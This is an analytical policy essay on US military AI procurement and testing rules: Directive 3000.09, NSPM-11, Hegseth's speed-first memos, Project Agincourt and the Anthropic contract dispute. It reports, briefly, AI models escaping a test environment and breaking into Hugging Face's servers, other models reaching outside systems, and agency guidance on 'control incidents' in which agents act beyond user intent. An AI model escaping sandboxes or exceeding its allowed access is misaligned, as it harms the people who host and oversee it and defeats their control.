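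A Pentagon order gives this claim some support. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 to speed up the approval of defenses against drones. Officials are to grant interim approval when testing points to low or manageable risk, so that units can use a system while the paperwork continues. If one service has tested a component, the others must use its results, and no service may repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The department wants to approve tested systems for connection to its networks in days or weeks. A company with good test results can therefore expect to sell sooner and to more customers, which gives it a financial reason to pay for testing.

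However, the same memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and it requires a signed explanation for every refusal. An official with little test data and some doubts would find it easier to approve than to refuse. The memo favors companies that have test results, but ExecutiveGov's account of it mentions no standard for how demanding the tests must be.

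### Where the argument from trust is weaker

Commanders usually don't buy the weapons they use. A program office signs the contract, so the company may already have been paid by the time a battalion decides it doesn't trust its drones and stops using them. The seller loses business only if the unit's complaints affect the next order.

Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's effort to set up a command for autonomous warfare, could shorten that path. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the project's office is to prototype an acquisition process that connects operators, developers and manufacturers and emphasizes rapid testing and fielding. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill would create a similar command with its own budget line and authority to conduct operational tests. People who hold the market view would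 like having users test what they are going to use, but this arrangement would also have an organization whose job is to field drones judge whether the drones are good enough.

Some military users also appear to adopt AI before they have reason to trust it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said up to 2 million people a week use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models. Before the platform arrived, about 80,000 people in the department used AI. Growth that fast suggests that few new users waited for proof of reliability. Much of the use is presumably office work, where a person can easily correct a bad draft.

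The argument from trust therefore works best for weapons, because their mistakes are deadly and hard to miss. It is less convincing for software that advises people. If a language model ranks the wrong building third on a list of twenty targets, the officer who reads the list may never learn of the error and so has no reason to lose trust in the model. For such software, the market view depends more on the rules, because users won't demand predictability on their own.

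### What NSPM-11 adds

Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't cover that language model, since the directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, but the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) does. Its assurance policy requires the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others with a national security role to ensure that all the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines each of these words, which the Pentagon's ethical principles never did in a form testers could use.

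The drone from the first section illustrates what the definitions would mean in practice. It is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, under given conditions, for example by identifying nine vehicles in ten at two kilometers in daylight. It is robust if it maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended use, such as smoke from a burning fuel depot. It is steerable if people can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues the objectives they set. Engineers might show this by training it to look for air-defense vehicles before trucks and confirming that it does. It is controllable if people can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action.

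A contracting officer could start from these definitions but would still have to supply the numbers. Like the directive, the memorandum leaves out calibrated uncertainty, so a drone that reports too much confidence in its identifications could meet all four definitions. The text doesn't oblige a company to read controllability as requiring accurate confidence scores, though one could reasonably argue that it does require them because an operator can't take corrective action without knowing which identifications are doubtful.

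The wording is weaker in two other places. AI must be "designed to be" reliable, which a company might satisfy with design documents instead of measured performance. A later sentence requires testing to assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability, most of which are information security terms. The list omits robustness, steerability and controllability, although the policy begins with them.

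The memorandum also orders several pieces of work that could turn the four words into something a buyer can check:

| Work | Who must do it | Due | Condition on funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update of Directive 3000.09 | Secretary of Defense | 3 September 2026 | General clause only |
| Plan for computing resources, including an AI test range | President's science adviser and budget director, with DoD and other agencies | 3 September 2026 | The test range depends on appropriations |
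| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of Defense and NSA Director | 3 October 2026 | General clause only |
| Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI | Secretary of Defense through the NSA Director, and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October 2026 | General clause only |
| Priority for research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability | All agencies | No date | Related work on capabilities and best practices depends on appropriations |

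The general clause makes the whole memorandum subject to available appropriations, so Congress could leave any of this work unfunded. Some items need little money, since officials can write test methods with existing staff and an agency can prioritize a research field by moving funds within its budget. A test range needs land or secure computers, people to run it and probably its own budget line, so it is the item most likely never to be built. It would also do the most to support the market view, because shared test methods have little effect without a place to apply them.

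### What the government has delivered

As with the revised directive, the government does not appear to have published the test range plan or the standard test methods as of 2 December 2026. Officials may still have met the deadlines, because the science adviser and the National Cyber Director review the test methods before any publication, and parts of them may be classified. Companies with the right clearances could already be working to the new methods. But a standard that few sellers can read will create a smaller market than a public one.

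The nearest public document is guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI, which the NSA (2026) released on 20 October with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other agencies. It recommends ten practices for preparing for, detecting and recovering from what the agencies call control incidents, in which AI agents take significant actions outside the user's intent, such as breaking into other systems or moving data out of them. The subject is close to controllability, but the document is advice, and the NSA didn't present it as a product of NSPM-11 when announcing it. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA also has a leading part in a government program for testing AI models. Companies join that program voluntarily, and the agency's deputy director did not name the ones that have.

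A less prominent Pentagon instruction, which took effect on 8 September, may be better evidence for the market view. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that software teams must treat AI-written code as unverified, review it about as rigorously as human-written code, and have a person approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. For proprietary software, they may use only AI services whose sellers agree by contract not to train public models on government data and to let officials audit and monitor use of the services. Unlike the Responsible AI memo of 2021, this is a formal instruction, and a seller that won't sign the clauses can't get the work. So the department can make an AI policy a condition of sale. These clauses cover data use and auditing, though, and the Pentagon's own developers are responsible for catching mistakes.

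### Whether the effect would spread to other AI

Some supporters of military testing hope it will affect AI well beyond weapons. They draw on the idea of differential progress, which means speeding up work that makes AI reliable and controllable relative to work that makes it more capable. If capability advances faster than reliability and control, people will hand important tasks to systems that fail in unexpected ways. A government can try to change this balance through regulation, and a large customer can change it by paying more for reliable systems.

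The military may be able to influence the wider AI market because it buys many of the same models as everyone else. NSPM-11 tells agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI where it suits the mission, and to update their purchasing to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum, eight leading AI companies agreed in May 2026 to put their products on the Pentagon's classified networks. Training a leading model is expensive, so a company would rather train one for all its customers than a separate one for the Pentagon. If the Pentagon's tests exposed a weakness that the company could fix only in the main training run, the cheapest response might be to fix it for everyone. Hospitals and banks would then also get a more reliable model, even if they hadn't asked for one.

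That outcome depends on where the company makes the fix. A filter or instructions added to the military version might be enough to pass the test, leaving the public model unchanged. The test also has to measure something general. Training a model to tell one army's trucks from another's doesn't help a hospital, but training it to lower its stated confidence when an image is unclear might. Better calibration of this kind would probably carry over best to civilian uses, but NSPM-11 doesn't mention or require it.

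The Pentagon's business must also be worth enough to influence the company. Nguyen counts the United States among the largest customers of this technology, and he argues that what governments and companies require and buy over the next three years will determine who operates at scale. The response to two security disclosures in 2026 suggests that AI companies care about federal work. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later disclosed three cases in which its own models had reached outside systems. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that technology companies were offering ideas to keep their federal contracts. It is harder to know whether the prospect of losing a customer changed how they train their models, because the safety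 measures under discussion were secret.

The military may also want properties that make general models less predictable in civilian hands. Ondrejka recounts that when Hugging Face's security team tried to analyze the break-in with commercial AI services, the services' safety controls blocked the work because it required submitting real attack commands. The team switched to a Chinese model that it could run itself, and Ondrejka concludes that defenders need better access to capable models. An agency with that problem would pay for a model that refuses less, and a steerable model can be made less restrictive as well as more cautious.

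Finally, differential progress requires reliability to improve faster than capability, and the Pentagon pays for both. The same memorandum that calls for controllable AI also calls for the most advanced models "without delay". If military money speeds up both equally, the gap between them stays the same. Better reliability could also encourage the services to give AI riskier jobs. The spillover mechanism is plausible, but the evidence so far is mostly about companies' motives, and nobody in this debate has pointed to a commercial model that became more reliable because of a military test.

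### A policy is not a purchase

Critics of the market view reply that officials have been writing such policies for years without changing much of what the Pentagon buys. Their best evidence is a GAO report of 14 October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO surveyed ten officials building ten AI weapons and tools, out of more than 300 such projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026.

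Ten officials are a small sample, some of the projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps toward the tenets. But the tenets specifically tell officials to write responsible AI into requirements, and after five years a substantial minority of these teams had not done so. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are only a memo.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil-liberties group EPIC, calls NSPM-11's assurances on constitutional rights "lip service". That complaint is more about surveillance and privacy than weapons that misfire, but it reflects the same suspicion that the safeguards are for show.

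Sellers have been more enthusiastic. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, tells clients that the memorandum's policies will likely become contract requirements. *National Security Memo/NSPM-11* (2026), by the government technology reseller Carahsoft, calls the memorandum a strong "demand signal" that rewards vendors who can prove security, controllability and resilience. It also claims that testing and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) are now prerequisites for a sale, which goes too far because in June the government had not yet written the testing methods. ExecutiveBiz's *Everfox Exec Ned Miller Highlights Opportunities in NSPM-11* reports similar optimism from a security company, but the products Miller expects to sell are protection against insider threats, secure data transfer and systems that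 allies can share. These may be valuable, but none of them makes a model's answers more predictable. Companies can respond to calls for "assurance" by selling the kinds of security products they already know how to make.

Supporters answer that requirements have to come before budgets. Officials can't pay extra for robustness until someone defines it, or fail a program on a test that doesn't exist yet. When Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June, Congress already had the administration's budget request for fiscal 2027, and the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its defense bill five days later. The first request that could fully reflect the memorandum is the one for fiscal 2028, normally due in early 2027. A lack of funding in December 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the memorandum won't create demand.

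Policy can also become law before it appears in budgets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that this year's defense bill would put some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into statute and require the department to report incidents and share details of its safety testing with Congress. Nguyen wants lawmakers to go further and fund independent evaluation. The goal has also been fairly stable across administrations. The Obama administration wrote the first directive, and the first Trump administration adopted the ethical principles. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reported that when the Biden administration reissued the directive, Deputy Secretary Hicks said it would keep the department at the cutting edge of both safety and new weapons. A company that must invest for years in reliability therefore has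 some reason to expect that the Pentagon will still want it.

The reply is much weaker for the older rules. The directive has existed since 2012 and the Responsible AI tenets since 2021, long enough for several budgets to reflect them. GAO's finding also concerns the requirements, which are supposed to come first. Supporters can fairly ask for patience with NSPM-11, which at least has owners and deadlines, but the record of the tenets suggests that a policy without an owner, a deadline and a test often never makes it into contracts.

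### What this view predicts

If the market view is right, contracts that the services sign in 2027 should contain measurable clauses on reliability, robustness and control, worded much like the memorandum's definitions. The fiscal 2028 budget request should include money for the test range. Companies with better results on the government's tests should win more orders, and at least a few should lose payments or contracts because of poor results. The memorandum already allows such penalties in principle, since it tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which include assurance. Formal waivers of the senior review should be rare, because users would want the evidence it requires.

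Contracts from before June 2026 offer a cleaner test of Directive 3000.09 itself. If the directive creates demand for predictable AI, the services should have set stricter reliability terms for target-recognition software they bought for munitions than for similar software they bought for intelligence units. The directive probably didn't cover the intelligence software. The comparison is harder for later contracts because NSPM-11 applies to both.

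Project Agincourt may provide the earliest evidence. Its leaders are due to confer with Congress on new acquisition authorities by 31 December 2026, according to Vincent. The mission statement in their memo of 30 November mentions speed, scale, low cost and "winning the cost exchange" (roughly, destroying things that cost more than the drones do), but not reliability. If the market view is right, the project will buy reliable drones anyway, because a cheap drone that attacks the wrong vehicle is of little use to the unit that launches it.

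## The case that the rules give way to speed

Two groups expect the testing rules to give way when the military is in a hurry. Officials around Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth think that slow procedures get soldiers killed and that DoD should drop the ones it imposed on itself. Critics describe much the same changes but fear the result, so the dispute is mostly about how the harm from a weapon that fails compares with the harm from one that arrives late.

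### The officials' argument

In a November 2025 speech on how DoD buys weapons, Hegseth said twice that the department wants to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Breaking Defense, a defense news site. Acquisition risk is roughly the chance that a program wastes money or buys something that falls short. Operational risk is the chance that troops fail or die on a mission. Hegseth was willing to buy a product that does 85 percent of the job and work on the rest later. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that many commissions and reports have found the buying system too slow and too concerned with minor requirements. It also notes that the system sometimes makes the services keep paying for weapons that operators no longer want.

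Whether 85 percent of a requirement is good enough depends on which requirement is missed. A commander can plan around a drone that flies 17 kilometers instead of the required 20. But if a drone identifies vehicles correctly 85 percent of the time, nobody knows in advance which identifications will be wrong, and the errors are a risk to anyone near the target.

Hegseth applied the same reasoning to AI in a memo of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that moving too slowly carries greater risks than "imperfect alignment" does. The memo doesn't define alignment. In AI research, the word means that a system pursues the goals its developers and users intend, but Hegseth may have meant that offices needn't all agree before a project goes ahead. The Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth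 at SpaceX*, shows that he repeated the line three days later, just after complaining about staffing and committee cycles that last months or years. On either reading, he wanted officials to move with less checking.

The memo also requires DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to measure how fast seven leading AI projects deploy and to report monthly. One of the projects develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks. Sellers of AI models must follow a schedule that gets their newest model into military use within 30 days of its public release, and Hegseth made this "a primary procurement criterion". Projects will keep or lose their funding mostly based on measures of how much people use their systems and how the systems affect missions.

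This comes close to paying demand for speed. The requirement includes a figure that a buyer can check, and a company that can't meet it may lose the sale. The memo sets no comparable figure for reliability or calibrated uncertainty. It orders benchmarks for "model objectivity", but those concern ideological tuning and truthful answers to users. Its "any lawful use" contract term is more about who controls a model than how well the model works.

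There is a reasonable argument for the 30-day rule. Hegseth wrote that the leading models become smarter and more robust every day. If so, an office that spends a year testing one model may leave its staff with a tool that makes more mistakes than its untested successor would. But a model that is better on average can still be worse at a particular military task, and 30 days leaves little time to test for that.

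### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

The strategy memo tells the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements" and to send other obstacles up for immediate resolution. The sentence granting this authority doesn't mention testing, but the same paragraph lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers DoD must eliminate, along with data sharing, contracting, hiring and approvals for software to run on military networks. In the January speech, Hegseth said DoD now treats barriers in these areas as operational risks, and he told people who want to block progress that they can work elsewhere. The board can therefore almost certainly waive testing rules that exist only as DoD policy.

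The board can't waive a statute, so a major weapon program still needs any operational test the law requires before full-rate production. But Directive 3000.09 is policy, so on a plain reading of the memo, the board could waive the directive's testing requirements too. The memo doesn't name the directive, though, and the directive has its own waiver procedure for the senior review. The memo doesn't require the board to publish its decisions. Congress now receives notice of waivers under the directive, but it might never hear that the board had waived some other testing policy.

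Officials deny that moving faster means careless work. The U.S. Army's *Department of War Overhauls Acquisition to Speed New Technology to Troops*, an article on an Army analysis center, describes the new approach as managing risk more intelligently, not "cutting corners". NSPM-11 rests on a similar hope, but Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) points out that fast adoption and accountability have historically traded off.

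### How the counter-drone memo builds in speed

The counter-drone memo that Hegseth signed in September 2026 allows interim approvals, requires the services to reuse each other's test results, and sets a deadline for almost everyone involved. Each approval step must have a named owner, a timeline and a way to escalate a dispute. If an official doesn't act on a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which appears to be the Pentagon's own announcement, lawyers should generally finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need.

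Every refusal goes to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads DoD's work on defenses against small drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reports that the task force will also store technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures. The task force's spokesman, Adam Scher, described the policy as "treating administrative delay as risk".

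Hegseth's corrected counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The earlier text gave a deputy general counsel for unmanned systems programs a part in coordinating legal support and reviews before fielding, and the correction removes that role. Finished legal reviews still go to the department's general counsel, but now through the legal adviser to the task force responsible for getting these defenses into use.

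The reporting rules should also let the task force, after a year, count every refusal and every delay, but no matching count of approvals that turned out badly appears in the published accounts. So DoD's senior officials will see the harm from caution more easily than the harm from haste, even if the two are equally large.

The memo doesn't change the rules on when troops may use counter-drone weapons or permit anyone to break the law or compromise safety. Officials may count delivery of a system as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely. Sharing results also makes more sense now that the task force has standard testing guidelines, which it adopted in March 2026, according to ExecutiveGov.

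Reusing a test result loses nothing if the second user has the same system and purpose. Reuse is harder to judge when only the place differs. A jammer that worked safely in a desert may behave differently in a port, where ships and cranes reflect radio signals. Someone has to decide before the deadline whether the port counts as a new use.

### Project Agincourt and proof by fighting

Project Agincourt's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, go further and claim that fighting, or something close to it, is a better test than the ordinary process. According to MeriTalk, they wrote in a 19 October letter that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the military expands and which it cuts. They added that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that combatant commanders must be able to use them in combat. Hegseth calls the model "warfighting acquisition".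 It brings military operators together with entrepreneurs and moves buying decisions and money closer to frontline units.

Advocates of speed are right that a weapon can pass every item in a test plan that engineers wrote years earlier for an enemy who has since changed tactics. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* describes a more demanding test. In July 2026 the US Army and four allies evaluated more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations against a regiment that was free to act as a real enemy would. Lithium-ion batteries struggled in temperatures that reached 50.5 degrees Celsius, a drone reportedly malfunctioned in an early test, and commanders saw the limits of the new systems under heavy jamming. A scripted test in mild weather would probably not have revealed most of these problems.

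Exercises are better at catching obvious failures, such as a flat battery, than errors that leave no visible trace. If a recognition model mislabels one truck in fifteen, it may do so only once or twice in a ten-day exercise, and nobody will know unless someone compares its labels with the actual vehicles. Competitions rank entrants against each other, so the best of three drones may still be too unreliable to use near friendly troops. Combat is the most realistic test, but the soldiers conducting it suffer the consequences when a system fails.

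The operational test office (DOT&E) is moving partway toward the same idea. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, it plans to use data from a program's whole life, including contractors' tests and the operational use of early versions. Field data would add to DOT&E's evaluations, whereas Agincourt's leaders want such evidence to determine what the military buys.

Much then depends on who collects the evidence. National Law Review reports that the project's own portfolio office is responsible for developmental testing, and a joint task force for autonomous warfare is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. According to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*, the project will measure success by how quickly scalable solutions reach operational problems. The project's leaders also wrote that "urgency does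 not excuse imprecision", but they gave no measure of precision.

The October letter gave no date for the start of operational testing. Vincent reports that if Congress doesn't pass legislation, the project's leaders expect the Secretary to delegate the authorities he already has.

### Weighing delay against failure

The officials' argument is a comparison of two expected losses, each the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that an overseas base faces four drone attacks a month. With its present defenses, 30 percent of attacks get through and each of those costs $5 million, so the base expects to lose $6 million a month. A new gun with target-recognition software would let only 10 percent through, which would cut the expected loss to $2 million a month, so each month without the gun costs an expected $4 million.

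The software might also have a serious fault, such as mistaking friendly helicopters for drones at dusk. Suppose the chance is 20 percent and the fault would cost $50 million before anyone corrected it. One month of testing would halve that chance, and six months would eliminate it.

| Choice | Loss from delay | Expected loss from the fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field the gun now | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
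| Test for one month | $4 million | $5 million | $9 million |
| Test for six months | $24 million | $0 | $24 million |

One month of testing is narrowly the best choice. Six months is far too long, as the officials would argue, but they would be wrong to skip the test.

Changing a single figure can reverse the answer. If the chance of a fault is only 5 percent, fielding the gun at once costs $2.5 million and is the best option. If the base suffers one attack every four months, six months of delay costs $1.5 million, so the full test is clearly best. If the fault could cost $500 million, perhaps because it might bring down an airliner, six months of testing is best even under heavy attack, costing $24 million against $54 million for one month and $100 million for none.

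In the January memo, Hegseth told officials to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war", which in effect fixes one of these figures, the rate of attack, at its wartime level in every calculation. That level is accurate for a unit in combat. But for a weapon that will spend its first three years in a warehouse, delay does harm only if a war starts before the testing would have ended. Officials can reply that nobody knows when a war will start, and that delaying the first version also delays every later one.

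The cause of the delay also matters. Task & Purpose's *Pentagon gives base commanders more control on countering drones* reports that the department's inspector general visited ten sites where drones had intruded. Several lacked the legal designation they needed, so they could respond only in limited ways or not at all. DoD could fix that without giving up any testing, and the same is true of some of the counter-drone memo's other targets, such as slow requests for radio frequencies. Officials may be able to get much of the speed they want without losing reliability. The dispute is over the speed that comes from shorter tests and safety reviews.

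Failures can also do harm inside the United States. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) notes that jamming a drone can disrupt the radar, communications and GPS of passing airliners. In February 2026, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion article, border personnel at Fort Bliss in Texas used a Pentagon laser against metallic party balloons they had mistaken for drug cartels' drones. Nobody had coordinated the shot with the Federal Aviation Administration, which temporarily closed the airspace around El Paso's airport the next day. The article doesn't blame AI, but recognition software could make the same kind of mistake. In November, Hegseth nevertheless cited the southern border as proof that the military can deploy such lasers "rapidly and safely" alongside civilian aircraft.

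Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* describes the Army's turn to "trivial mass", meaning large numbers of expendable machines that cost little but are more likely to be lost. If one in five of these drones crashes on the way to its target, the Army can send more. This reasoning accounts for the loss of the drone, but not for the serious damage it could do by attacking the wrong vehicle.

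The calculation also leaves out what people learn by using a weapon. Hegseth argued in January that DoD never learned because it never accepted failure. Early use may well reveal faults that a test range would miss. A service could put the gun on one base, have an operator confirm each shot, and keep testing in the meantime. That would provide some of the protection immediately and put fewer aircraft at risk from a fault. An interim approval could require these limits, so the value of such approvals depends heavily on their conditions.

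### When every copy has the same fault

*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the January memo, objects to treating oversight and speed as a zero-sum tradeoff. It argues that the memo makes governance a "negotiable exception" rather than a baseline and departs from DoD's earlier practice of checking a system throughout its life. The new approach shifts the burden of justification from the person who wants to skip a test to the tester, who has to justify the delay.

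Critics can also challenge the arithmetic. The example assumes a fault affects only one base, but every copy of a program has the same faults. Suppose a base depends on 100 interceptors, each of which fails 10 percent of the time. If worn parts cause the failures, about ten interceptors fail in any attack and the other 90 can still defend the base. If the cause is a flaw in their shared recognition software, all 100 fail together in about one attack out of ten and work in the rest. Both cases average ten failures per attack, but if ten failed interceptors cost $10 million and the loss of the base costs $1 billion, the shared flaw raises the expected loss per attack from about $10 million to $100 million.

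War would probably make this worse, because the enemy chooses the conditions. A flaw might show up once in a thousand training flights, then appear on every flight after an opponent discovers which decoy or paint pattern triggers it. An opponent who finds such a flaw in peacetime has good reason to keep it secret until a war. Years of trouble-free service at home would then be weak evidence of how the system would perform in the first week of fighting.

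Officials have two answers. The first is quick correction. The January memo calls for feedback from operators within days and for updates faster than an enemy can adapt, but fast updates can also spread a new fault to the whole fleet overnight. The second is variety. Agincourt's leaders want each theater to choose its own mix of systems, and the memo requires designs that let a program swap components from different suppliers. Variety would limit shared failures if the suppliers' software differs, but it would help much less if several companies built their drones on one commercial model or trained them on the same images.

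Correcting fielded systems quickly requires people to watch them, and DoD has few specialists to help. GAO's October report found that the department was unlikely to fill the vacant posts in its Responsible AI division, according to KJZZ. DoD agreed with the recommendation to fix the understaffing but had not acted on it by 22 October.

### What this view predicts

If the rules give way to speed, contracts the services sign in 2027 would likely contain delivery dates, model-update deadlines and unit prices, but few measurable reliability terms. Officials would often renew interim approvals on the same evidence before the longer tests are finished. Programs would rarely miss a fielding date because of a poor test result.

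Formal waivers of the senior review may be rare even if the rules give way to speed, because a program office that can use an exempt category, a faster buying route or the Barrier Removal Board has little need to ask for one. A low count of waivers therefore wouldn't show that the rules are working. Stronger evidence would be a service that refused, because of unreliability, to field a weapon its units badly wanted. People who hold the market view expect such refusals at least sometimes, while people who expect speed to win think they will hardly ever happen.

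Officials expect each version of a weapon to fail less often than the last, and they expect Agincourt to drop the systems that do badly. Critics expect known faults to remain in service because units need large numbers of weapons, and the worst faults to appear only against a capable enemy. The first years of Agincourt's competitions could provide some evidence. Suppose a cheap, popular drone attacks the wrong vehicles in an exercise. If Agincourt drops it, or withholds payment until the company fixes the software, competition will have created paying demand for reliability with little help from Directive 3000.09. If Agincourt buys thousands anyway and adds a warning to the manual, the critics will have been right.

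## The case that the military buys control, not predictability

The market view and the speed view disagree about how much the Pentagon cares whether AI behaves as expected. People who hold the third view think the Pentagon cares more about who controls the AI. In their view, DoD pays for AI it can direct and stop, and tolerates a good deal of unpredictable behavior within limits it sets. Events in 2026 provided some strong evidence for this view. In February, DoD moved to drop a model Hegseth had praised because its maker, Anthropic, would not give up two limits on the model's use. In June, President Trump told agencies to make sure that no company could disable AI the military depends on.

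### Three meanings of "control"

Controllability, as NSPM-11 defines it, is mostly a matter between a system and the people running it. Officials and companies also use "control" for two other properties, so it helps to name all three:

- Operator control: the person using the system can stop it or correct it.
- Compliance: the model carries out the lawful instructions it receives.
- Vendor independence: the company that made the model can't restrict how DoD uses it, switch it off or change it.

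An Army headquarters might use a language model to summarize intercepted messages and propose targets. The headquarters has operator control if the officer on duty can reject a proposal or close the program. If the model refuses a lawful request to summarize a message because the message describes a killing, compliance has failed. If the company's terms forbid using the model to choose targets, the headquarters lacks vendor independence, even if the model has never refused a request. A model with all three properties could still propose a school as a target, because none of them concerns how often the model is wrong.

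Directive 3000.09 and the newer contract terms emphasize different properties:

| | Directive 3000.09 | Contract terms and NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator control | Clear controls, procedures for switching functions on and off, and a weapon that breaks off or consults the operator at its limits | NSPM-11 requires controllable AI but gives no details |
| Compliance | The weapon must finish its engagements within the commander's intended limits | NSPM-11 requires steerable AI; "any lawful use" removes contractual bans but not a model's own refusals |
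| Vendor independence | No rule on a seller's terms of use | The main purpose of "any lawful use" and of NSPM-11's vendor clause |

A company that sells the Army a missile usually has no say in where the Army fires it, so the directive's drafters had little reason to think about sellers. The maker of a language model, however, may run it on its own servers, attach a usage policy and train it to decline some requests.

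### What the contract terms require

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo directs officials to put "any lawful use" language into every DoD contract for AI services. The instruction appears in a passage on responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

The word "lawful" matters because Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, not a statute. If DoD skipped the senior review and built a language model into a weapon that chooses its own targets, it would violate the directive but might not break any law. A company that accepts the clause therefore relies on DoD to follow its own rules, which DoD can rewrite or waive. A limit in the company's contract would still apply if DoD changed the directive.

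The clause governs what DoD may ask a model to do, but a model trained to refuse certain requests will keep refusing them regardless of the contract.

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, deals with the vendor's power over the system itself. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no commercial entity or adversary has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It isn't clear whether the approval condition applies to all of these actions or only to modification. If it applies to all of them, a company could keep a safeguard that DoD knew about and accepted. If it applies only to modification, even an agreed safeguard might breach the policy when it blocks a use.

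The clause would make AI more predictable in one respect. If a company can't change a model without approval, the model testers examined in March is the one a unit uses in June. But a company that finds a dangerous fault would also need approval to correct it.

The memorandum requires agency heads, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, including contracts on which those companies are only subcontractors. Agency heads may end a contract for default, meaning the company failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. A single refusal might not amount to a pattern.

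Agency heads may also issue waivers of up to a year, such as for urgent operations or testing. They must report each one in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. DoD must tell Congress about waivers under Directive 3000.09, but the memorandum doesn't require it to tell Congress about these.

An agency could in principle use the same penalty against a company with unreliable models. But the order to revise Directive 3000.09 again emphasizes authority, requiring the update to ensure that the AI DoD adopts will "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The order covers reliability only by requiring the update to be consistent with the memorandum's general policies. Nguyen and Horowitz's essays for the Council on Foreign Relations distinguish who controls a deployed system from what it may lawfully do, and the vendor clause addresses only control.

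### The limits Anthropic wanted

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute. The two sides mostly did not contest the record it sets out.

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024, and in March 2025 they began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one. Agencies could use it to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. DoD did not treat these two limits as a security risk at the time, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

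During talks in fall 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, DoD told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Starting in December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

Reliability was a central reason for Anthropic's limit on weapons, but not the company's only concern. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake might be. In an email of 15 January, he said the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not meant to second-guess military operations. On surveillance, he argued mainly that existing law had not kept up with AI, though he also warned that Claude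 might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values.

Amodei also offered several times to help DoD move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

### The Pentagon's answer

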